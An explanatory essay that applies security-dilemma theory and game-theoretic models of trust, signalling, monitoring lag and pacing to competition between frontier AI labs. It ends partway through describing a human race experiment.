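# Mistrust among frontier AI lab leaders as a security dilemma between firms

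## The security dilemma, and what it would take for firms to be in one

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Leaders of the main labs have said in public that racing to build stronger systems is dangerous, and that they race partly because they do not trust competitors to slow down if their own lab does. Scholars of international relations have studied similar situations since the mid-twentieth century and call them security dilemmas. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, those steps make its neighbours less safe, and the neighbours respond in kind, even if no state wants to attack another.

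The theory of the security dilemma concerns states that arm. It may or may not apply to labs, which are companies that have customers and investors and can be held to contracts in court. The remedy depends on whether it does. The political scientist Charles Glaser explained in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because a show of strength may increase the fear that drives its behavior. Similarly, if labs are racing out of fear, mutual reassurance could slow them down, but if they are racing for the prize, reassurance mostly helps whichever lab intends to cheat.

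### The spiral of fear

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace the security dilemma back to Thucydides, who gave fear as the first motive for the growth of the Athenian empire, and to Hobbes, who distinguished invading for gain from invading for safety. They credit the modern version to John Herz (1950) and Herbert Butterfield (1951). Most later work uses Robert Jervis's formulation.

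*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce rules. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few ways to protect themselves that don't also threaten others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

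Jervis thought the dilemma was stronger when the people in charge did not understand it. A government that knows its own arms are for defence tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, and so takes any objection as proof of bad intent. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that a country that complained about the treaty was betraying a guilty conscience. Jervis also reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and concluded that building was better, but he never considered the case in which neither country built.

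The theory can also lead people into the opposite error of seeing fear in a rival who isn't afraid. British leaders in the 1930s, who believed that needless alarm had helped cause the First World War, treated Hitler as if he had limited grievances that fair treatment would satisfy.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. The second is whether observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Jervis combined these into four "worlds". When attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, the situation is "doubly dangerous", because a state that only wants safety has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and has reason to strike first. When defence has the advantage but the postures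 look alike, the dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can usually find policies that do not threaten one another. When attack has the advantage but the postures look different, aggression is still possible, but preparations for it give warning. When defence has the advantage and the postures look different, the situation is "doubly stable".

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage, and they built armies and made plans accordingly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. The Washington naval agreements of 1922, by contrast, made it harder for Japan and the United States to attack each other at home. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands.

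Glaser added motive as a separate variable. According to a George Washington University summary of his theory, an opponent may be a state that wants only security or a greedy state that wants to revise the status quo, and a state's strategy should depend partly on what it knows about its adversary's type. From here on, a security seeker is an actor that would restrain itself if it were sure that others would, and a greedy actor is one that wants the gain from winning even when others restrain themselves.

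Other realists doubt that the distinction helps much. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete, whatever the balance between attack and defence. John Mearsheimer objected on different grounds in *Security Studies*, writing that Glaser's theory is normative and does not explain. That objection has some force for labs, because showing that two labs would both do better by slowing down gives their leaders advice but doesn't explain why they are speeding up.

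### Two games and a trust threshold

Jervis explained the problem with two games, each with two players who simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats labs as cooperating when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, and as defecting when they fall below it. (All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.) Labs that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. More recent proposals concern pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The games apply to both kinds of cooperation.

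In the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters, each player prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

| Stag hunt | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the order of the top two payoffs. Each player now likes best to defect while the other cooperates.

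| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Call the payoffs R (both cooperate), T (the lab defects alone), P (both defect) and S (the lab cooperates alone). Suppose Lab A thinks that Lab B will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is the better choice when

p·R + (1 − p)·S > p·T + (1 − p)·P.

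Collecting terms gives p·(R − T) > (1 − p)·(P − S). If R is larger than T, cooperation pays once p exceeds

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice. With the stag hunt numbers it is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. If something reduces the loss from being the only one to hold back, so that S rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and no value of p satisfies the condition, so a lab defects even against a rival it trusts completely.

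Askell and colleagues wrote the same inequality for AI companies and drew five factors from it. One is trust, which is p. The other four correspond to the payoffs of the four outcomes that Jervis had labelled with pairs of letters.

| Payoff | Outcome for the lab | Jervis | Askell and colleagues | What lowers the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Both cooperate | CC | Shared upside | A higher R |
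| S | It cooperates alone | CD | Low exposure | A higher S |
| T | It defects alone | DC | Low advantage | A lower T |
| P | Both defect | DD | Shared downside | A lower P |

Jervis thought that S, the loss from being exploited, has the strongest effect on the dilemma. A hunter who will starve tonight without food goes after the rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. Supporters of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, because they thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Russians got it first. Their opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to wait and see.

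An AI race is a stag hunt only if R is larger than T, and the fullest argument that it is concerns governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that the assumption behind racing, that such a system would overpower any military, also makes racing dangerous. Losing control of the system would threaten the winner too, and rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. These dangers reduce T below R, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what the paper calls a trust dilemma. The argument assumes that states put survival first. Companies may not, and a chief executive who thinks the danger is small may see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried rival sees a stag hunt.

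Even in a true stag hunt, cooperation can be harder than a threshold of 0.67 suggests, because a lab may have more than one rival. If it has three that decide independently, and a single defector is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all three cooperate is p³, where p is the chance that each one does. To meet the threshold, p must be about 0.87, or about 0.79 with S at 1. Independence is a strong assumption for companies that watch one another closely, and if all three would follow the same leader, the requirement for each falls back towards 0.67.

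Trust must also be mutual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a stag hunt in which each player may be a "bad type" that always defects. If everyone knows that the first player is peaceful but the first player has serious doubts about the second, both defect. The first defects because of its doubts, and the second defects because it expects the first to do so. When both players move at once, mutual defection remains possible at any level of trust, because a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect too.

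Taking turns can reduce the trust a lab needs before it shows restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also modeled a version in which one side moves first and the other responds after an imperfect look at what the first side did. With the stag hunt numbers above, a lab that moves first and expects its rival to answer in kind compares 4p from restraint with 2 from racing, because its own defection would bring defection in return. It therefore needs trust of only 0.50. If the rival mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, the lab needs trust of 0.56, and at one time in four, moving first no longer helps. For labs that train models in private, much depends on the monitoring lag, the time between a change in a firm's internal development and the moment its rivals can see it.

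### Signals, and the devices states use

When trust starts below the threshold, someone has to raise it. Andrew Kydd, who built the standard model of how states do this, defines trust as one player's estimate of the probability that the other is the kind that would return cooperation. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy actor would lose too much by imitating, so others can learn something from it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

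His model has two rounds, with less at stake in the first than in the second. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives it simple payoffs. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, a hostile player gets 1 and 2, and either loses 1 if the other exploits it. Both types run the same risk by cooperating, but only the hostile one also gives up a larger payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner. The first-round stakes can therefore always be set so that a benign player cooperates and a hostile one doesn't. Suppose each side puts the chance that the other is benign at 0.2, far below the 0.5 a benign player would need to cooperate in a single round. The stakes in the first round then have to be between 0.40 and 0.67 times those in the second. Below that range a hostile player does better by pretending to be benign, and above it even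 a benign player won't cooperate. If the chance is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25.

Yoder and Haynes ran this game with human subjects. Reassurance worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But people cooperated less often than the model implies, stayed unsure after even the best signals, and had much more trouble when they began with little trust. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust should not prevent rational players from cooperating. It may have hindered the subjects partly because, when trust is low, reassurance works only within a narrow range of stakes, and a small error about the other side's beliefs is enough to miss that range.

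Scholars also disagree about how often fear causes conflict. Kydd concluded in a later book that conflicts between two genuine security seekers should be a small share of those we observe, especially when information is good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, however, model a repeated game in which a player cannot tell when the other side has misread its move. They find that two peaceful players can end up in conflict with substantial probability, even if misreadings are rare.

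States have used four main methods to build trust. The first is a series of small, reciprocated concessions. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one superpower should announce a modest concession, carry it out even if the other side promised nothing in return, and go further if the other side responded. Jervis explained that this can work because, in a series of small transactions, each party sees whether the other has kept its side and loses little if it has not.

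Verification is the second. Jervis noted that inspection cannot rule out a later change of intentions, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning, which may be enough to make cooperation safe for now. Katzke and Futerman observe that verification has succeeded in the past where inspectors could distinguish the forbidden activity from civilian ones and where that activity was separate from the rest of the economy. They expect a state's superintelligence project to meet both conditions. A lab's project hardly meets either, because the potentially dangerous system is also the lab's next product.

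A conditional commitment binds a party to act if others do, or if some event occurs. OpenAI published one in 2018, which Askell and colleagues cite. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The promise lowers a rival's fear of losing, but OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualify and what counts as close.

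The last device is a guarantee from a third party. States find this hard to get because there is no authority above them to give it. Jervis's example comes from within a country, a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. Fear of being the last to leave might have started a rush to leave, so the guarantee would have made people more likely to stay. Such a guarantee raises S, as in the step from 0.67 to 0.50 above.

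### What changes when the players are firms

Labs, unlike states, are subject to a higher authority. Courts enforce contracts, regulators set standards, and people who suffer harm can sue. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made them bear more of the cost of their failures. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and the damage from a disaster could exceed any company's ability to pay.

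The government that could guarantee an agreement between labs may also forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, so two companies that agree to release fewer products might violate it. States face no equivalent law when they agree to build fewer missiles.

Firms can also end a rivalry by merging, which states seldom do. Researchers who move between firms bring a fair idea of what their old employer was working on and how reliably its leaders keep their word, so rival firms should misread each other less often than governments do. These moves make a technical lead harder to keep.

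A chief executive who wants to slow down answers to investors who have paid for growth, and can lose the job for doing so. Jervis described a similar problem in states, where leaders cannot bind their successors and a military-industrial lobby may value arms for their own sake. A rival therefore has to judge both whether a lab's leaders would keep a promise and whether they will still be in charge when the time comes to keep it.

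The largest difference between firms and defensive states is that firms profit from winning. Askell and colleagues list what the first company to develop a technology may gain: customers who find it costly to switch, early access to scarce hardware and talent, and patents or secrets. They add that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. They also stress that people who work at companies care about more than profit. Still, most companies exist to seek an advantage over competitors, and the public usually gains from it. In ordinary business, T is larger than R. Someone studying defensive states may assume that they would rather all hold back than win, but anyone who describes a race between labs as a security dilemma has to show that this is true of these particular companies.

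### Attack, defence and survival for a lab

Since labs can't invade one another, the closest equivalent to an attack is a lead that does lasting damage to a competitor. A lab with a good enough model can take a competitor's customers, and the competitor then loses its researchers and its access to chips. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case, drawn from the literature on sudden progress, in which one company pulls years ahead and uses its systems to undermine competitors or seize resources. The equivalent of defence is whatever lets a lab stay in business and catch up.

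The balance between attack and defence therefore depends largely on how quickly a follower can close a gap. If it takes months, a lab that pauses alone loses some revenue, S is tolerable, and its leaders can wait to see what others do. If a lead compounds, because the best model speeds up work on the next one, then S is very low and moving early is decisive. Fast progress also leaves fewer chances to punish cheating. Jervis pointed out that indefinite repetition, which allows such punishment, makes even a prisoner's dilemma behave much like a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid development would bring the race closer to a game with a single round.

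"Survival" has at least two meanings here. The first is survival as a company. A lab can go bankrupt or be bought, which is painful, but its staff find other jobs and its owners may come out rich, so in this sense it has far less to fear than a state facing conquest. The second is survival of the catastrophe lab leaders warn about, in which a careless competitor builds something that harms everyone. Even a well-funded company can fear this intensely, but the fear depends on a low opinion of the competitor. A leader who thought the rival just as careful would lose little by coming second, which fits Jervis's remark that a state loses less from being exploited when the other state has compatible values.

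An outsider can't always tell a safety-minded lab's research from a bid to win. Some work is almost purely defensive. Protecting a model against theft, or studying how to detect deception in it, threatens no competitor. Training a larger model is harder to interpret. A lab may say that it needs the strongest systems to learn how they fail, and this may well be true, but the same systems bring in revenue and advance the frontier. Jervis described the same difficulty with research into hunting submarines. A state that wanted only to deter attack could give up this research to show that it had no designs on the other side's missile submarines. But it also needed the research to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and the two purposes looked alike from outside.

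On both variables, then, labs are closer to the dangerous end of Jervis's scheme than to the stable end. It is hard to tell whether a lab is doing capability research for safety or for victory, which puts labs in one of his two worse worlds. How quickly followers catch up determines which one.

### Two tests

Each of the following cases raises the question of whether fear or the desire for gain drove the conduct. A lab whose leaders act from fear should slow down when rivals visibly do, and should welcome limits that bind every lab, including its own. A lab seeking gain will keep going when rivals hold back, and will favour limits that mainly restrict them. What leaders say about their motives is weak evidence, because those seeking gain have good reason to claim to be afraid. Sometimes the question will have no clear answer. Jervis wrote that asking whether Germany in 1914 wanted world power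 or only to protect its position is partly misleading, since its leaders saw war as the best route to both. A lab that believes the leading lab will be both rich and safe is in a similar position.

The second test is whether the step a lab took to reassure its rivals gave them reason to believe it. A lab that meant to cheat must stand to lose too much by taking the same step, and rivals must be able to see the step while they still have time to respond. A published promise fails the first requirement if the lab can drop it without penalty, and a sincere slowdown fails the second if nobody outside the company can detect it.

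## What game models say about when rival firms slow down

The payoffs used so far for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma were illustrative. Economists have tried to derive payoffs for an AI race from things a firm might know or guess, such as what a lead is worth, how dangerous the technology is, and how soon a rival's conduct becomes visible. Their models reach conflicting conclusions, and much of the conflict comes from whether firms can respond when a rival speeds up or slows down, or must each choose only once.

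### Racing at an expected loss

In the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks does more than skill to decide who wins. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the risk of disaster also rises when the teams know more about one another. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

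*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level.) In the model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical market size, firms can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

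A firm can rationally join a race that it would not start alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that gets it first and nothing to the other, and a catastrophe is worth −300 to each. A firm developing AGI alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and it would do better not to develop AGI. But if its rival is going ahead regardless, staying out has an expected payoff of −0.3 × 300 = −90. Joining the race gives the firm an even chance of winning, though haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 35 percent. The expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −72.5, which is better than −90.

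These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. Both firms get 0 if neither develops AGI, and the trust threshold is 0.47, so each will hold back if it thinks the other is about as likely as not to do the same. If the chance of catastrophe falls to 20 percent when one firm develops AGI alone and 25 percent when both do, the lone developer can expect +20 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance could therefore stop a firm that races at an expected loss but not one that races for profit, even though the first may look more reckless.

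Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company can convincingly promise to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the Harris School of Public Policy article, Bueno de Mesquita added that a firm may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep pace. In terms of the first test, support for common limits can show that a firm is a security seeker without showing that it is public-spirited.

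*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a related but less hopeful model. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe makes this region wider. A firm suffers the same loss whoever causes the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares deploying with waiting, and only the prize affects its choice. The paper finds that well-designed private liability can still deter deployment, presumably because only the firm that caused the harm has to pay.

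The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if a firm's restraint has no effect on its rival. If the rival responds by holding back too, the risk of catastrophe falls.

### Two firms that can change speed

Shortly after several lab leaders had called for pacing, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built a model of when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

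Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions' preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate (a chance per unit of time) that may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Systems already above the threshold still create risk during a pause.

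Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The gain, set by α, is larger than the loss, set by β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g along the threshold and run no risk. If both race, they move at speed 1 and leave it behind. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

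V(pace) = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) and V(race) = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard, which may be rising. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.9. Pacing together is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing together is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345.

The main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions.

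| Effective hazard | With the example's numbers | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing what happens when both firms race with what happens when both pace. Racing makes their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, the extra profit outweighs the risk. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever the firm does. Slowing to g loses the firm (1 − g)α of profit growth, since the rival's capability grows either way, but avoids danger for as long as the firm is ahead. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader will slow down for a while even if it has no reason to trust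 its rival.

The region between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so trust matters over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

### Where trust matters and where it doesn't

In the low-risk region, both firms do better by racing, so the game is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.4, two tied firms get 0.417 from racing together and 0.40 from pacing together. Each would rather race even if it were certain the other would pace, and a treaty binding both to pace would leave both worse off. The public might still want them to slow down, because a disaster would harm many other people and the model includes only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took account of some of the harm to others.

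In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the paper's example, a leader exactly on the threshold, with a lead of 0.1, slows to the safe pace. Its rival continues at full speed and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again, having avoided risk only briefly and lost its lead. Slowing down in this way is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the beginning is worth 0.3448, so the leader is right not to slow down if its rival always races.

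Under the same assumptions, if the rival stops racing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader. This figure does not appear in the paper but follows from its formulas. Racing is still worth 0.345, because a rival that is behind runs at full speed in either case. Slowing down is worth only 0.340 if the rival exploits it, so the leader faces a stag hunt, with a trust threshold of 0.0052 / (0.0251 + 0.0052), or about 0.17.

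The threshold is low because the leader has little to lose. Its lead is small, and it would know at once if its rival kept racing. With a lead of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.48. With a lead of 0.3, slowing down immediately isn't worthwhile even if the leader trusts its rival completely, because the rival would take too long to catch up. Trust is therefore most useful when the lead is small.

Whether rival firms slow down also depends on how far they have already gone. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, two tied firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 units past the threshold. Beyond that point, both do better to keep racing because of the profit they would forgo and the risk they would run while waiting. Firms that could have kept to a safe pace early on may therefore be unable to return to it profitably.

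### How long a rival can hide

In the game so far, each firm sees its rival's speed at every moment. In practice, labs train and use models for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed monitoring lag, L. A new model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only L units of time after the firm builds it.

Consider two firms that have agreed to pace. To enforce the agreement, each will race for good as soon as it discovers that the other has broken it. A cheat can develop at full speed for L units of time before the rival learns of it, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close. Cheating is worth

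B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds,

where Λ(s) is the hazard that has built up after s units of racing. The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers everything after the discovery, when both firms race and the cheat keeps its lead. If the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, the agreement holds only when B(L) is no larger than V(pace). Below the lower cutoff no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff no lag is too long.

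With a constant hazard λ and the same α, β, r and g as before, the formula simplifies to

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) · [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Setting this equal to 0.40 gives the longest lag at which the agreement can hold. The results in the last column were calculated from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest tolerable lag |
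|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |

One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. The numbers are illustrative, so 0.61 can't be converted into months. The general result is that the tolerable lag shrinks much faster than the hazard. Reducing the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, cuts the tolerable lag by a factor of seven. At 0.6, a firm loses so little if the agreement collapses that a short period of secret racing is enough to make up for it. Firms that see only moderate danger therefore need to monitor each other much more closely than firms that see severe danger.

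The formula also explains why models in which firms choose only once give such pessimistic results. If the rival never finds out, cheating at a hazard of 0.9 is worth 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from mutual pacing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival finds out promptly, cheating leads to a race worth only 0.345, and the same two firms are in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR.

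In the game model, an undeployed AI system creates no risk. This assumption may make the lag look less harmful than it is, because a lab that uses a powerful system internally could lose control of it before any rival knew it existed.

### Rivals who might never stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. The paper, which they finished two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examines what happens when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop.

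In one model, two firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. But if news of a stop arrives too slowly, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain.

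In the next version of the model, a rival may be what game theorists call a crazy type, which never stops, whatever the other firm does. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and they become even less likely to as trust grows.

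Faster detection can help or hurt, depending on how the firms try to stop. If one firm stops first and hopes the other follows, faster detection helps it because it spends less time exposed. If both plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped, and faster detection strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. In the paper's numerical example, where a firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, stopping on a common date works only if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average falls to about 0.56, so neither approach works between those two values.

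In this example, an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational is enough for a firm to stop first, because stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth only 1.18. A firm that thought the technology less dangerous would need more trust. Monitoring can't completely replace trust, because even with instant detection, a firm in the example won't stop first unless it sees at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is rational.

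*Racing to the precipice* finds that information is dangerous. In its model, a team cannot use what it learns to reward restraint or punish cheating, so information only intensifies the race. When firms can respond to each other, the effect of information depends on what they learn. News that a rival has slowed down supports cooperation, unlike news that it has a narrow lead.

### More labs, and a danger they disagree about

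Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are two firms and that each knows the hazard. Labs disagree about the hazard, which could prevent cooperation even between firms that hide nothing from each other. Suppose that one lab puts the effective hazard at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.9, with the other numbers as before. The first would rather race than pace together. The second would rather pace together, but it races because it knows that the first will. To the worried lab, a sincere optimist looks the same as a crazy type. Evidence about the danger might change the outcome, but signals of good faith would not.

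*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a calibrated model with three labs to study the role of the number of labs. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. It hopes to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan took the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

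| Arrangement | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

The model separates the reasons for haste. With N labs, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

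Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is Nr rather than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. For three labs, the sum is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

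On these figures the prize accounts for most of the haste, which suggests that the labs are driven more by gain than by fear. But Gan fitted κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and other assumptions give the prize a smaller share. The share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab is first made to count all of the danger it adds, the prize explains only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two is 65 percent, but it drops to 44 percent if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75.

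The labs in Gan's model set their research shares only once, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they all promised to keep to the common pace, each would gain by speeding up again. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the size of the prize determines whether they respond to a small slowdown at all. This is less encouraging than the commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Promises might well be more valuable in a model where labs could punish those who broke them.

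Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding the moment they make it. None can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its research adds, so they slow to the common pace without a rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research raises the threshold at the rate g whatever the firms do, and a higher g makes pacing easier to sustain. But labs do much of the safety research themselves, so slowing down could change g. If they moved people from capabilities to safety when they slowed down, g would rise. If the most useful safety research needed stronger models, g would fall, and slowing down would achieve less. In Gan's model, better safety research also leads labs to race harder. If safety research became a quarter more productive and labs kept the same speed,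 the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance drops only to 66 percent.

### Race games with people and language models

All these results assume that firms calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. Each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against 1.0 for Safe if the opponent chose Safe, and 2.0 against 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race had a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player in front won 100 points, which tied players shared. A winner who had chosen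 Unsafe could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict how that person would play.

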